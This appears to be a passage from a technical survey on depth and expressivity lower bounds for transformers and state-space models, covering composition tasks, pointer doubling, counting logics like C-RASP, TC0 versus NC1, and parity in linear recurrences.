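In an example with $L=2$, the starting value is 2 and the first table is (3, 1, 2). The second table has two rows, (5, 2, 6) for $w_1=1$ and (4, 1, 3) for $w_1=2$. The model reads 5, 2, 6, 4, 1, 3, then 3, 1, 2, then 2, and finally the query $w_1$. The first table maps 2 to 1, so the answer is the first entry of the row that the query selects, which is 4 for $w_1=2$ and 5 for $w_1=1$.

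A decoder with $L+1$ layers and one head per layer can compute the composition entirely at the last token. Layer 1 fetches $i_0$ from the preceding token, layer 2 looks up $i_1$, and each further layer makes one more lookup. To select a single entry, the head encodes each entry's address as $D$ bits followed by their complements, and encodes the target address the same way. The encodings of two equal addresses have an inner product of $D$, and those of two different addresses have at most $D-1$. The head multiplies these inner products by $\log^2 n$, so a wrong entry gets at most $e^{-\log^2 n}$ times the weight of the right one, and even $n$ wrong entries together barely change the average.

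### Players who forget

For the lower bound, Chen and colleagues give each table to a different player, and the starting value and the query to two more. The players communicate in $L$ rounds, one for each layer. In every round, each player sends everything she has to all players whose part of the input comes before hers. Each of those players replies with at most $2Hdp$ bits for every token she holds. She keeps the replies, but the players who sent them forget what she told them.

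One round can simulate one attention layer. The players exchange partial sums as in the three-player game for hybrids, with separate sums for each head and each of the asking player's tokens. The forgetting represents the causal mask, which prevents earlier positions in a decoder from receiving information from later ones.

The number of bits in a reply depends on how many tokens the asking player holds, so a player with a long table could receive another player's whole table in one round. Chen and colleagues prevent this by making each table far longer than everything that follows it in the input.

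The proof tracks what the later players cannot learn. After $\ell$ rounds, there is a set $R$ of possible contents for the tables $z_\ell,\dots,z_L$ and a set $Z$ of possible contents for the rest of the input. For any fixed choice from $Z$, every choice from $R$ leads to the same messages to the later players. Chen and colleagues call such a pair of sets an indistinguishable decomposition and build it round by round.

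To get from round $\ell$ to round $\ell+1$, they pick a small collection of versions of the table $z_\ell$ that lead to many different values of $i_\ell$, and move this collection from $R$ to $Z$. Then they use the pigeonhole principle to fix the messages of the next round, choosing the set of messages compatible with the most versions of the remaining tables and discarding the other versions.

Fixing the messages separately for each version of $z_\ell$ could use up $R$ very quickly, but a single set of replies works for the whole collection. The players after $z_\ell$ have so far received the same messages for every version in the collection, so they also send the same messages in the next round. The players before $z_\ell$ have no memory of it, so their replies to the players after $z_\ell$ cannot depend on the version. Roughly speaking, each layer lets the last token catch up by only one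 table.

After $L$ rounds, $R$ contains only versions of the table $z_L$, and the player with the query has to give the same answer for all of them. But $w_{L-1}$ can still have any value, and $i_{L-1}$ can still have many. For the answer to always be correct, all the tables in $R$ would have to agree on every entry that some combination of $w_{L-1}$ and $i_{L-1}$ reaches. Only a very small set of tables can agree on all those entries, and $R$ is larger than that set, so the players must be wrong on some input.

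In *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs*, Arunachalam, Dutt and colleagues (2026) reused this bound to compare transformers with quantum circuits. They generalized the task by adding copies of the tables and addresses to the input. A quantum circuit of depth proportional to $\log\log n$, followed by one AND gate, can solve this generalized task. A constant-depth decoder still needs a width that grows as a power of $n$, though the power is smaller than in the original theorem. They remark that almost all known techniques for proving lower bounds on transformer width rely on communication complexity.

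### From the theorem to actual sizes

The exact statement is that an $L$-layer decoder fails whenever

$$Hdp \le n^{2^{-4L}},$$

for depths up to roughly $\log\log n$. With a million tokens, the right-hand side is $10^{6/16}$, or about 2.4, for one layer, and $10^{6/256}$, or about 1.06, for two. The precision alone is normally at least $\log_2 n$, which is 20 bits here, so the theorem excludes no usable model at this length.

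The theorem does not limit transformers of practical size at any realistic input length. A layer with 32 heads of 128 coordinates and 16-bit numbers has $Hdp = 2^{16}$. The theorem applies to layers of this size only from $2^{256}$ tokens for a one-layer model and $2^{4096}$ for a two-layer model. The direct count by Peng and colleagues is much stronger where it applies, because it shows that one such layer fails on tables of more than about 5,300 entries.

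The theorem does not settle how much width $L$ layers need for the task. With the table sizes that the proof uses for $L=2$, the input has about $(16Hdp)^{112}$ tokens, so the theorem excludes widths up to about $n^{1/112}/16$. Two layers are certainly enough if layer 1 brings the whole smaller table to the last token, because layer 2 can then make the second lookup. That table has about $n^{5/7}$ entries. The theorem leaves open the range between $n^{1/112}$ and $n^{5/7}$, and the true requirement may well be near the upper end.

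The theorem is therefore asymptotic and does not directly apply to models of practical size. It is valuable because it proves an unconditional strict depth hierarchy for decoders.

### How the causal mask avoids a barrier

Before this proof, researchers had reason to think that unconditional bounds for multi-layer transformers were beyond current methods, because proving them might settle famous open problems about circuits. Chen and colleagues confirmed this concern for encoders, in which every position attends to the whole input, including later tokens.

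Chen and colleagues consider circuits with symmetric gates, such as majority and parity, whose output depends only on how many of their inputs are 1. An encoder can simulate such a circuit by using its positions as gates. For a circuit with $L$ levels and $s$ wires, the simulation uses $6L$ layers and an $Hdp$ of order $(s/n)^2$. So if someone proved that 18-layer encoders need $Hdp$ of order $n^\epsilon$ for some task, three-level circuits for that task would need on the order of $n^{1+\epsilon/2}$ wires. When they wrote, nobody had a non-trivial bound even for three-level circuits with a number of wires proportional to $n$.

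The simulation relies on positions that can read from anywhere. In a decoder, the early positions hold most of the data but never receive the query, and the late positions have little room for it. The proof uses this restriction when it treats the replies as independent of $z_\ell$. Without the mask, players before $z_\ell$ would receive information about it, and their replies could vary with the version.

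The barrier concerns encoders whose weights may differ between positions. If all positions share their weights, a standard theorem about running time gives a lower bound, but Chen and colleagues consider that bound uninteresting because it only reflects how few weights the model has.

### Pointer doubling

For other lookup chains, a decoder needs far fewer layers than steps. The main example is the $k$-hop task, which Clayton Sanford, Daniel Hsu and Matus Telgarsky studied in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*. A hop starts at some token, goes back to the most recent earlier occurrence of the same token, and then moves one place to the right. The answer is the token on which $k$ hops end. It looks like a task for $k$ layers, but Sanford and colleagues proved that

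$$\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$$

layers are enough, with one head each and a constant number of coordinates of about $\log n$ bits. For 1,000 hops this gives 11 layers.

The table shows what each position holds after each layer when the input is d, e, c, d, b, c, a, b, a and $k=4$. The entries for hops are positions, and a dash means that no such position exists.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
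|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | d | e | c | d | b | c | a | b | a |
| Layer 1: previous token | – | d | e | c | d | b | c | a | b |
| Layer 2: one hop | – | – | – | 2 | – | 4 | – | 6 | 8 |
| Layer 3: two hops | – | – | – | – | – | 2 | – | 4 | 6 |
| Layer 4: four hops | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 2 |

Layer 1 copies the previous token to each position. Layer 2 finds the latest position whose previous token matches the current one. For position 9, which holds an a, that is position 8. In every later layer, each position copies the pointer stored at the position it points to. In layer 3, position 9 copies position 8's pointer, which leads to 6. In layer 4, it copies position 6's pointer, which leads to 2, where the token is e. Following the hops one at a time gives 9, 8, 6, 4, 2.

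A transformer can double the length of its pointers with each layer because it updates all positions in parallel. Recurrent models with a small state cannot do this, and Sanford and colleagues proved that they need at least $k$ layers. Versions of attention that use less computation also lose this ability. Performer approximates the attention matrix with a low-rank one, and Longformer lets each position attend only to a window around it and to some regularly spaced tokens. For chains whose length is a small power of $n$, both need at least $k$ layers unless they do nearly as much computation as full attention.

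### A lower bound that depends on a conjecture

The claim that $k$ hops require a number of layers proportional to $\log k$ depends on a conjecture about parallel computing. The model of massively parallel computation splits the input among many machines, each with far too little memory to hold all of it. In every round, each machine can perform any computation on its own data and then exchange as many messages as fit into its memory. Sanford and colleagues proved that such machines can simulate a transformer in a number of rounds proportional to its depth if the product of its width and number of heads grows more slowly than $n$.

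The "one-versus-two-cycle" conjecture says that distinguishing a single cycle through $N$ nodes from two cycles through $N/2$ nodes each takes a number of rounds proportional to $\log N$. Hopping can distinguish the two cases, because $N/2$ steps along the edges lead back to the start only if there are two cycles. Assuming the conjecture, Sanford and colleagues showed that the depth needed for $k$ hops must grow at least in proportion to $\log k$. This holds when $k$ is a power of $n$ up to $\sqrt n$ and the width times the number of heads stays below $k^{1-\epsilon}$.

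The conjecture was still open in December 2025. *Simulations between Strongly Sublinear MPC and Node-Capacitated Clique* (2025) explains that it is equivalent to the general statement that some problem solvable with logarithmic memory has no parallel algorithm of this kind with fewer than logarithmically many rounds. A proof would be a major result, because unconditional lower bounds on the number of rounds are hard to prove in this model.

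Even if the conjecture is true, the bound gives only the rate of growth. The machines may need several rounds per layer, so the argument cannot show that four hops require all four layers used in the construction. It gives a conditional hierarchy but does not separate neighbouring depths.

### What a late query does to a decoder

Both tasks are chains of lookups, but one takes a layer per step and the other takes only a logarithmic number of layers. This is because the tasks differ in what each position can compute before the last token is used.

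In the $k$-hop task, every pointer depends only on tokens to its left, so a decoder can find them all in layer 2 and start doubling. In the task with the query, the tables are in reverse order, so each entry of $z_1$ comes after the table $z_2$ in which it has to continue. This would allow the same doubling if the row of $z_2$ did not depend on $w_1$, which comes at the very end. In the example above, the entry $z_1(2)=1$ leads to 4 or 5 depending on the query, and the position that holds this entry never receives the query. It could store the results for all possible queries if there were only two, but Chen and colleagues make the number of possible queries far too large for the results to fit into the model's width.

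Only the last token can therefore continue the chain, and it makes one lookup per layer.

An encoder does not have this problem. Its first layer copies the query to every position. Each table entry can then find its successor, and the pointers double as before. Chen and colleagues show that an encoder of polylogarithmic size needs at most $2\log_2 L + 1$ layers. For $L=16$ that is 9 layers, while a decoder with 16 layers needs a width that grows as a power of $n$. The theorem thus gives an unconditional separation between encoders and decoders. (With up to four tables, the encoder's bound is no lower than the decoder's $L+1$ layers, so the saving begins at five.)

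The advantage depends on the order of the input. If the query came first, the mask would no longer stop the table tokens from attending to it, and a decoder could use doubling as well. The same decoder can also solve the task by generating intermediate results, which uses extra tokens in place of extra layers.

### Depth that grows with the logarithm of the length

Doubling also helps with problems that no fixed number of layers is likely to solve. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) studied looped transformers, which repeat the same block of layers more times for longer inputs. The weights and width stay the same for all input lengths, and the precision is of order $\log n$ bits for an input of length $n$. They proved that about $\log_2 n$ repetitions are enough for every regular language, meaning any language a finite automaton can recognize. This includes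 tracking the shuffles of five cups, which diagonal SSMs cannot do at any fixed depth.

The method merges neighbouring moves in pairs and then merges the pairs, as a computer does with the updates of an SSM. It works because a single position can hold a whole shuffle of five cups, or any combination of such shuffles. In the composition tasks, a table takes up many positions, and no single position can hold two tables combined.

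The looped model has $8\lceil\log_2 n\rceil+9$ layers. It uses much of this depth to find which positions take part in each round, which requires integer division. If each layer can have its own weights, $4\lceil\log_2 n\rceil+5$ layers are enough. By this formula, a transformer with 32 layers can handle any regular language on strings of up to 64 tokens, and one with 80 layers can handle up to 262,144. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000, which are calculated without rounding the logarithm up.) An earlier construction also had logarithmic depth, but it needed different weights for every input length and an unusual kind of transformer.

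Their second result concerns graph connectivity, the question of whether a path leads from one given node to another. Let $B_\ell(i,j)$ mean that there is a path of at most $2^\ell$ steps from $i$ to $j$. Then

$$B_{\ell+1}(i,j) \quad\text{holds if and only if}\quad B_\ell(i,k) \text{ and } B_\ell(k,j) \text{ hold for some } k.$$

One layer checks all the triples $(i,k,j)$, and a second collects the results for each pair $(i,j)$. Including the layers for setup and readout, the construction uses $2\lceil\log_2 n\rceil+18$ layers for a graph with $n$ nodes. Thirty-two layers are enough for 128 nodes, and 80 layers are enough for about 2.1 billion.

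These numbers are less impressive given that the construction adds $n^3$ blank tokens to the input, one for every triple. That is more than two million tokens for 128 nodes and about $10^{28}$ for 2.1 billion nodes. Some of its attention heads also have no causal mask, so it does not describe an ordinary decoder.

Sanford and colleagues had shown that transformers can solve connectivity in undirected graphs with logarithmic depth and without the blank tokens. Their depth grows with $\log D$, where $D$ is the largest distance between two connected nodes, but the width grows as a small power of the input length and the weights may depend on the length. The cycle conjecture again implies that the depth cannot grow more slowly. Graph neural networks, which send messages only along the graph's edges, do much worse on a closely related problem, where their depth times the square root of their width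 must grow roughly as the fourth root of the number of edges.

Adding width is far less efficient than adding depth for these problems. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer of fixed depth and polynomial width can solve only problems in TC0, provided its weights for each length can be computed with little memory. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. Most complexity theorists believe that tracking five cups is outside TC0. If they are right, a model of fixed depth would need a width that grows faster than any power of $n$, whereas a deeper model needs only four more layers each time the length doubles.

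This comparison would have a different result in the models that Sanford and Chen and their colleagues use. Those models let each position compute any function of its data, so a width slightly above $n$ always replaces depth, because one layer can then hold the whole input and compute anything from it. Merrill and Sabharwal also take into account the feedforward network that processes the data. Bringing all the shuffles to one position is then not enough, because a shallow network of reasonable size still could not multiply them.

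## Proofs from logic for transformers on inputs of any length

For transformers that use the same weights at every input length, logic gives a strict depth hierarchy that doesn't depend on any conjecture. The proof translates a transformer into a formula about the text up to the current position. One formula can contain another, as in "there is an earlier b with an a somewhere before it", and each attention layer adds one level of nesting. Logicians can prove that some statements need a certain number of levels.

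### Hard attention and "since"

Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023) gave the first hierarchy of this type in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*. Under hard attention, a head picks the single earlier position that matches best, or the latest one if several tie, instead of averaging over positions.

The matching logic is linear temporal logic. Its main operator is "since", where "$\phi$ since $\psi$" is true at a position if $\psi$ was true at some earlier position and $\phi$ has been true everywhere in between. One head can evaluate this by finding the latest earlier position where $\psi$ is true or $\phi$ is false, then checking whether $\psi$ is true there. If it is, $\phi$ has held ever since; otherwise, $\phi$ failed at that position, after any earlier $\psi$. A "since" inside another "since" has to be evaluated first, so it needs a lower layer.

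Yang, Chiang and Angluin also translated each layer back into one level of "since". Transformers with $k$ layers of hard attention therefore recognize exactly the languages definable by formulas with $k$ nested levels of "since". With any number of layers allowed, they recognize exactly the star-free languages.

The hierarchy then follows from a theorem that Kousha Etessami and Thomas Wilke proved about the logic in 2000. Their languages consist of the strings of a's, b's and c's that contain $k$ a's in a row once the c's are deleted. For $k=2$, let $Q_a$ mean "the current letter is a", and let $\psi$ be $Q_a \wedge (Q_c \text{ since } Q_a)$. The string qualifies if $\psi$ is true at the last position or was true earlier, that is, if

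$$\psi \;\vee\; (\text{true since } \psi).$$

This formula has two levels. Three a's in a row need three levels, and so on without end.

Hard attention is a doubtful model of real transformers because it cannot count. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, point out that theories based on it predict that transformers cannot tell whether a string has more 1s than 0s. In their experiments, small transformers learned this task and still solved it on strings longer than those in training.

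### A logic that counts

Yang and colleagues proved a depth hierarchy for softmax attention in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*. Their logic replaces "since" with counting. The term $\#[\phi]$ is the number of positions, up to and including the current one, where $\phi$ is true. A formula can compare sums of these counts and combine the comparisons with "and", "or" and "not". A formula's depth is how deeply its counts are nested. C-RASP is a small programming language whose programs correspond to these formulas, with the same depth.

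For example, the following formula defines the strings that consist of some a's followed by some b's:

$$Q_b \;\wedge\; \#[Q_a] \ge 1 \;\wedge\; \#\big[\,Q_a \wedge \#[Q_b] \ge 1\,\big] = 0.$$

The string must end in b, contain an a, and have no a after a b. The string abab fails the last condition.

| | a | b | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First level: number of b's so far | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Is this an a that comes after a b? | no | no | yes | no |
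| Second level: number of such a's so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The depth of a formula is unrelated to how deeply the text is nested. A formula of depth 2 can check that brackets of one type match, however deeply they are nested. It checks that the total numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal, and that the number of positions where closing brackets outnumber opening brackets so far is zero. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) also gives a program of depth 2 for brackets nested at most four deep.

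### One layer for one level

Yang and colleagues proved that transformers with $k$ layers and no position encodings recognize exactly the languages of depth-$k$ formulas, provided that each input starts with a marker. This equivalence depends on the rounding convention. Only the two sums inside attention are exact. Each term in those sums has a fixed number of bits, and the model always rounds their quotient down to a fixed number of bits.

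When a formula is turned into a transformer, an attention head can test the comparison $\#[Q_a] \ge \#[Q_b]$. The head attends equally to all positions so far, with value 1 for each a, −1 for each b and 0 for the marker. Its average after $i$ letters is $(\#[Q_a]-\#[Q_b])/(i+1)$, and the comparison is true when this is at least 0. If there is one fewer a than b after a million letters, the average is about −0.000001. With 8 bits after the binary point, rounding down gives −1/256, which is still negative. Rounding to the nearest number would give 0, and the comparison would wrongly come out true. For comparisons with a constant, the marker carries the constant as its value.

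The other direction relies on a query vector with finitely many bits having finitely many possible values. For each fixed query, what a position adds to the sums depends only on that position. Each sum is therefore a weighted total of counts: the number of positions whose contribution has a 1 in its last bit, plus twice the number with a 1 in the next bit, and so on. Long division then gives the bits of the quotient, using only comparisons between such totals. The feedforward network acts on finitely many bits at one position, so "and", "or" and "not" can express it, and the whole layer adds one level of counting.

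This translation preserves depth but not size. For queries with 16 coordinates of 8 bits each, it has to distinguish $2^{128}$ cases. Altabaa and colleagues proved that C-RASP needs exponential size for a retrieval task that softmax transformers solve efficiently. They also trained small transformers that handled the $k$-hop task at lengths not seen in training, although judging by C-RASP, the task should be hard. C-RASP is thus a poor guide to retrieval tasks. The depth hierarchy is unaffected because it holds for formulas of any size.

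The depth a language requires also depends on the logic used to measure it. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) compares two logics that define the same languages. Expressing "exactly 1,000 a's" takes 1,000 nested levels in the logic that can only test whether something happened earlier, but only one in the logic that can count. In experiments, one transformer layer was enough.

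Which languages a transformer can recognize depends on the rounding convention. According to *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), softmax transformers that round everything recognize, in one model of arithmetic, only the regular languages of automata that never return to a state they have left. If they add floating-point numbers from left to right, as is standard, they can also recognize some other star-free languages. With exact sums, they can likewise recognize languages outside the first class, but not all star-free languages.

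### Alternating blocks

Let $L_k$ be the set of strings made of exactly $k$ alternating blocks of a's and b's, starting with a. For example, aabbb is in $L_2$ and abbaa is in $L_3$. A string is in $L_k$ if it contains the letters a, b, a, … ($k$ of them) in that order, possibly with gaps, but does not contain b, a, b, … ($k$ of them) in the same sense. Checking for each further letter takes one more level of counting, so depth $k$ is enough to recognize $L_k$. Yang and colleagues proved that depth $k$ is not enough to recognize $L_{k+1}$, for any fixed width and number of bits.

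The threshold moves by two blocks if the task is next-token prediction. Here the model reads a string that is known to be in $L_k$ and reports after each letter whether the string could end there. A transformer of depth $k$ can do this for $L_{k+2}$ but not for $L_{k+3}$. For $L_3$, a single layer suffices, because the string may end exactly when the current letter is an a and there has been a b:

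$$Q_a \wedge \#[Q_b] \ge 1.$$

The model doesn't have to check the first block, which is guaranteed, and it can tell from the current letter which kind of block it is in. The paper's overview figures use the word "recognizing" with this second threshold, but the threshold for recognition in the strict sense is $L_k$ against $L_{k+1}$. The experiments with these languages use the prediction task.

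### Rectangles that no condition crosses

At the end of the string, the value of a depth-1 formula can depend on the count of each letter and on the last letter, but not on the order of the other letters. The proof of the lower bound reduces any deeper formula to this case.

Suppose that a formula of depth 2 defines $L_3$, and that its inner conditions are $\#[Q_a] \le 2\,\#[Q_b]$ and $\#[Q_a]+\#[Q_b] \le 10$. We can draw a string as a path in the plane that moves one step right for each a and one step up for each b. Each inner condition is then a half-plane. After three a's and twenty b's, the path is at the point (3, 20). Over the next five a's and five b's, in any order, it stays inside the rectangle from (3, 20) to (8, 25). Everywhere in this rectangle the first condition is true and the second is false. Now compare

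$$a^3b^{20}\cdot b^5a^5\cdot a \qquad\text{and}\qquad a^3b^{20}\cdot a^5b^5\cdot a.$$

The first string has three blocks and the second has five. The inner conditions have the same values in both prefixes and at both final letters, and they do not change in the middle. The outer counts are therefore equal, so the formula accepts both strings or neither.

Other inner conditions need a different rectangle, but a suitable one always exists. The proof starts with a long, low rectangle above all horizontal boundary lines. A sloping line can cross only a short stretch of it, so the line misses either the left third or the right third. Repeating this for each line leaves a rectangle that no line crosses. Its upper edge is at the string's total number of b's, so that only a's remain for the suffix.

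For a formula of greater depth, this removes one level at a time:

1. Find a rectangle on which all the innermost conditions are constant.
2. Fix a prefix that leads to the rectangle and a suffix of a's that leads away from it.
3. Replace the innermost conditions by their values. In the middle these are constants, and in the fixed parts they depend only on the position and the letter totals.

Each round lowers the depth by one and adds one block to the prefix. From the second round on, the boundary lines can also depend on the prefix, but one can always add enough b's to get above them. After $k-1$ rounds, the formula has depth 1 and the prefix has $k$ blocks. Swapping the order of the letters in the middle then changes the number of blocks from $k+1$ to $k+3$, and the formula cannot detect the swap. (For odd $k$, a and b exchange roles in the choice of rectangle.)

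The argument gives no useful estimate of the length at which a shallow model must fail. Each line triples the width that the first rectangle needs, and a single 8-bit output can have 255 thresholds, each of which is a line. One such output can therefore require more than $10^{121}$ letters, while trained shallow models fail on strings of a few hundred letters.

Yang and colleagues also study a logic that can count in both directions. Each level of this logic gains two blocks, because a formula can pick a letter in the middle and check both sides of it. The resulting hierarchy settled an open question about the depth of a restricted class of threshold circuits.

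### Compared with the composition bounds

| Task | Attention | Depends on a conjecture | Same weights at every length |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k$ a's in a row, ignoring c's | hard | no | yes |
| Alternating blocks | softmax | no | yes |
| Composition with a late query (Chen and colleagues) | softmax | no | no |
| $k$ hops (Sanford and colleagues) | softmax | yes | no |

Among the softmax results, the block theorem has the better entry in both of the last two columns. However, fixing the weights for all lengths strengthens the positive half of a separation but weakens the negative half, because the theorem then has fewer models to rule out.

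Two layers are enough for every $L_k$ on strings of at most $n$ letters, if the width can grow with $n$. The first layer checks, for each of about $n^2/2$ pairs $(x,y)$, whether the text so far has exactly $x$ a's and $y$ b's. The second layer collects the pairs that occur, which together determine the whole string. The block theorem therefore shows that a shallow model must grow with the length of the input, but not how fast. Chen and colleagues give a rate of growth, but it is very slow.

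The theorem still limits length generalization, because a model with $k$ layers that seems to have learned $L_{k+1}$ must make errors at some input length.

### What position encodings change

The transformers discussed so far have no position encodings, so they get information about order only from the causal mask. If a model can single out the previous token, the languages $L_k$ no longer form a depth hierarchy, because two layers are enough for any $k$. The first layer can mark each letter that differs from its predecessor, and the second can count the marks.

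Yang and colleagues therefore use languages $E_k$, which allow any number of neutral letters e anywhere in a string of $L_k$. They extend the logic with two operations that add no depth: looking back one position and testing the position's remainder modulo a fixed number. Then they pad the string so that neither operation helps. If a formula looks back at most $Y$ steps and $M$ is a common multiple of its moduli, they put $M(Y+1)-1$ e's after every letter. Looking back from any a or b then reaches only e's, and the positions of all the a's and b's have the same remainder for each modulus. A depth-$k$ formula for $E_{k+1}$ in the extended logic would thus give an ordinary depth-$k$ formula for $L_{k+1}$, which doesn't exist.

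The paper proves the hierarchy for three common position encodings. Sinusoidal encodings and RoPE rotate vectors by an angle proportional to the position, and ALiBi lowers attention scores in proportion to distance. With ALiBi, the weight of distant positions rounds to zero, so looking back a finite distance is enough. For the two rotating encodings, the proof assumes that the angles are rational multiples of $\pi$, so that they repeat. The angles normally used are not rational multiples of $\pi$, and even angles that are can have a very long common period. The paper predicts that the limits will appear only on extremely long inputs, and its experiments leave out position encodings.

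### No counterpart yet for state-space models

For SSMs, the known results of this kind show only that a given number of layers is enough. Alsmann, Noori and Lange (2026), in *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics*, translate temporal formulas into diagonal SSMs with one layer for each level of the formula. They don't prove that fewer layers would fail, and they leave a hierarchy by nesting depth to future work. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* shows that $k$ layers of Gated DeltaNet suffice for a star-free task that decomposes into $k$ flip-flops. No matching lower bound for star-free languages seems to have appeared.

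The languages that separate transformers by depth don't give a depth hierarchy for SSMs, because two SSM layers can recognize every $E_k$. The first layer codes a as 1 and b as 2. At each of these letters it divides its state by 4 and adds the code, and at an e it leaves the state unchanged. The first two base-4 digits of the state then give the last two letters other than e, so the readout can detect whether a new block has begun. The second layer counts the blocks, using a counter of about $\log_2 k$ bits. The same method works for $k$ a's in a row. The first layer stores the last $k$ letters other than c, and the second records whether they were ever all a's.

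Transformers and SSMs stack different components. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* proves that C-RASP corresponds to iterated wreath products of the integers, which are counters that read other counters. C-RASP cannot express a flip-flop, but a single SSM layer can. A depth hierarchy for SSMs would need star-free tasks in which flip-flops control other flip-flops and a short memory of recent letters cannot replace that control.

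A proof would also have to specify how numbers are rounded. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* constructs a Gated DeltaNet without negative factors that uses rounding errors to tell even lengths from odd ones. Grazzi and colleagues had ruled out such a model doing this in exact arithmetic.

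## What no fixed number of layers computes, and what can replace layers

Some tasks can't be solved with any number of layers that doesn't grow with the input. A different state update or extra tokens can help with these tasks.

### A ceiling that depends on a conjecture

If the state of an SSM layer starts at zero, its update adds up to

$$h_t = \sum_{j \le t} A(x_t)\,A(x_{t-1})\cdots A(x_{j+1})\,b(x_j).$$

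In Mamba the matrices are diagonal, so this takes only products and sums of ordinary numbers. In S4 every product is a power of the same matrix. Constant-depth circuits with majority gates can compute both, and stacking a fixed number of layers keeps the circuit's depth constant. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* concludes that S4 and Mamba with any fixed number of layers solve only problems in TC0, if their numbers have on the order of $\log n$ bits for an input of length $n$.

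Tracking the shuffles of five cups is in NC1, the class of problems that logarithmic-depth circuits with two-input gates can solve. Every other problem in NC1 reduces to it, so a TC0 circuit that tracked the cups would make TC0 and NC1 equal. Most complexity theorists expect the two classes to differ. If they do, no fixed number of S4 or Mamba layers can track the cups.

The solvable-group theorem gives the same result for diagonal SSMs without relying on a conjecture. But it assumes that the number of bits stays fixed as the input grows, while the TC0 argument allows it to increase slowly. If TC0 and NC1 turned out to be equal, the theorem would still hold, but we would not know whether using a few more bits for longer inputs could help.

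As of early December 2026, no one seems to have proved either that TC0 equals NC1 or that they differ. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the question as long-standing and open. AI systems have recently settled several related questions, so its status needs checking more often than it used to. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) indexes the results in theoretical computer science that an OpenAI model had produced by October. They include a proof that randomness adds no power to computation with logarithmic memory, but none of the titles concerns TC0 and NC1. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, according to *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Computational Complexity, 2026). That result doesn't separate TC0 from NC1 either.

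### Parity and the place of the nonlinearity

Parity is in TC0, so this ceiling doesn't explain Mamba's failure on it, which comes from the non-negative factors. The negative factors with which Grazzi and colleagues repaired it also work for DeltaNet, a linear recurrence with the matrix

$$A = I - \beta\,kk^{\top},$$

where the token determines the vector $k$ and the number $\beta$. If $k$ has length 1, the matrix multiplies the part of the state along $k$ by $1-\beta$ and leaves the rest unchanged. With $\beta$ between 0 and 1, that factor is positive and a DeltaNet of fixed precision cannot recognize parity. With a range up to 2, the factor can be negative, and it can.

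Lizaire and colleagues give a more general reason why depth might not help. A second-order RNN multiplies its state by the input at every token. If a model has nonlinear functions only between its layers, they argue, each multiplication requires moving up one layer, so a fixed number of layers is too few for long inputs. They state as a theorem that some single-layer second-order RNN computes a function that no such stack of fixed depth and width can compute. They add that this holds for arbitrarily complex nonlinearities, and they apply it to parity.

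For parity, that can't be right. In their version of the task, the inputs are 1 and −1, and the model reports whether the number of −1s so far is even. One layer of width one can do this:

$$h_t = h_{t-1} + \frac{1-x_t}{2}, \qquad y_t = \cos(\pi h_t).$$

The state counts the −1s, and the cosine is 1 for even counts and −1 for odd ones. The recurrence is linear, and the only nonlinearity acts on the way up. This works at every length if the counter is exact. (A 32-bit floating-point counter gets stuck at $2^{24}$, about 16.8 million.)

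The appendix's assumptions exclude this example. The activation functions must be homeomorphisms, meaning continuous functions with a continuous inverse. Tanh qualifies, but cosine doesn't, because it has the same value at 0 and at $2\pi$. The appendix also assumes arbitrary real inputs, generic weights for the second-order RNN, and unlimited precision.

The proof then counts dimensions. Suppose a layer of width two has read three numbers and stores $x_1+x_2+x_3$ and $x_1-x_3$. If the inputs change from (1, 1, 1) to (2, −1, 2), both stored numbers stay the same, but the product of the inputs changes from 1 to −4. A layer of any fixed width has this problem once the sequence is long enough, and no activation function can fix it. The theorem therefore holds for a single layer and real inputs. It doesn't apply to bits, because bits can't change by arbitrary amounts and a single number of unlimited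 precision can store a whole sequence of them.

The extension to several layers is doubtful even for real numbers. Suppose all inputs are positive. The first layer takes their logarithms, the second adds them, and an exponential function at the top turns the sum into the product. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the sum is about 3.18 and the output is 24. Two layers can therefore compute a running product of any length using only functions that are homeomorphisms on their domains. The published proof assumes that the top layer must store either the whole input or an earlier state of the second-order RNN together with all later inputs, but here it stores only the sum of logarithms.

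The logarithm trick works because ordinary multiplication is commutative, and it has no counterpart for matrices. The theorem may well hold for matrices too, but the proofs about the five cups are better evidence that depth cannot replace a recurrence that multiplies, because they don't depend on the trick.

### Matrices that move numbers around

One layer is enough for the five cups if it uses a suitable matrix, such as a block-diagonal matrix with one 5×5 block. The state holds five numbers, one for each place in the row, and each token's matrix moves them to their new places.

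Permutation-diagonal models use a similar idea. Their matrix scales each number in the state and then moves it to a new place, adding together any numbers that land in the same place. The product of two such matrices has the same form, so merging updates still takes little compute. One layer can recognize any regular language. Merrill and colleagues proved that adding layers never takes these models beyond NC1.

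DeltaNet changes the state along only one direction per token. With $\beta=2$ and $k=(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, its matrix is

$$I - 2kk^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix},$$

which swaps two numbers. One layer can therefore track any number of cups if every token is a single swap. An arbitrary shuffle of five cups can take four swaps. The layer can make several of these steps per token, as in the DeltaProduct design, or lower layers can break the shuffle up first.

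Merrill and colleagues took the second route by constructing two four-layer models, one from DeltaNet and one from the related design RWKV-7. Both multiply any sequence of 3×3 matrices whose entries are −1, 0 or 1. The first three layers rewrite each block of matrices as a product of matrices that the design allows, and the fourth multiplies all of these together.

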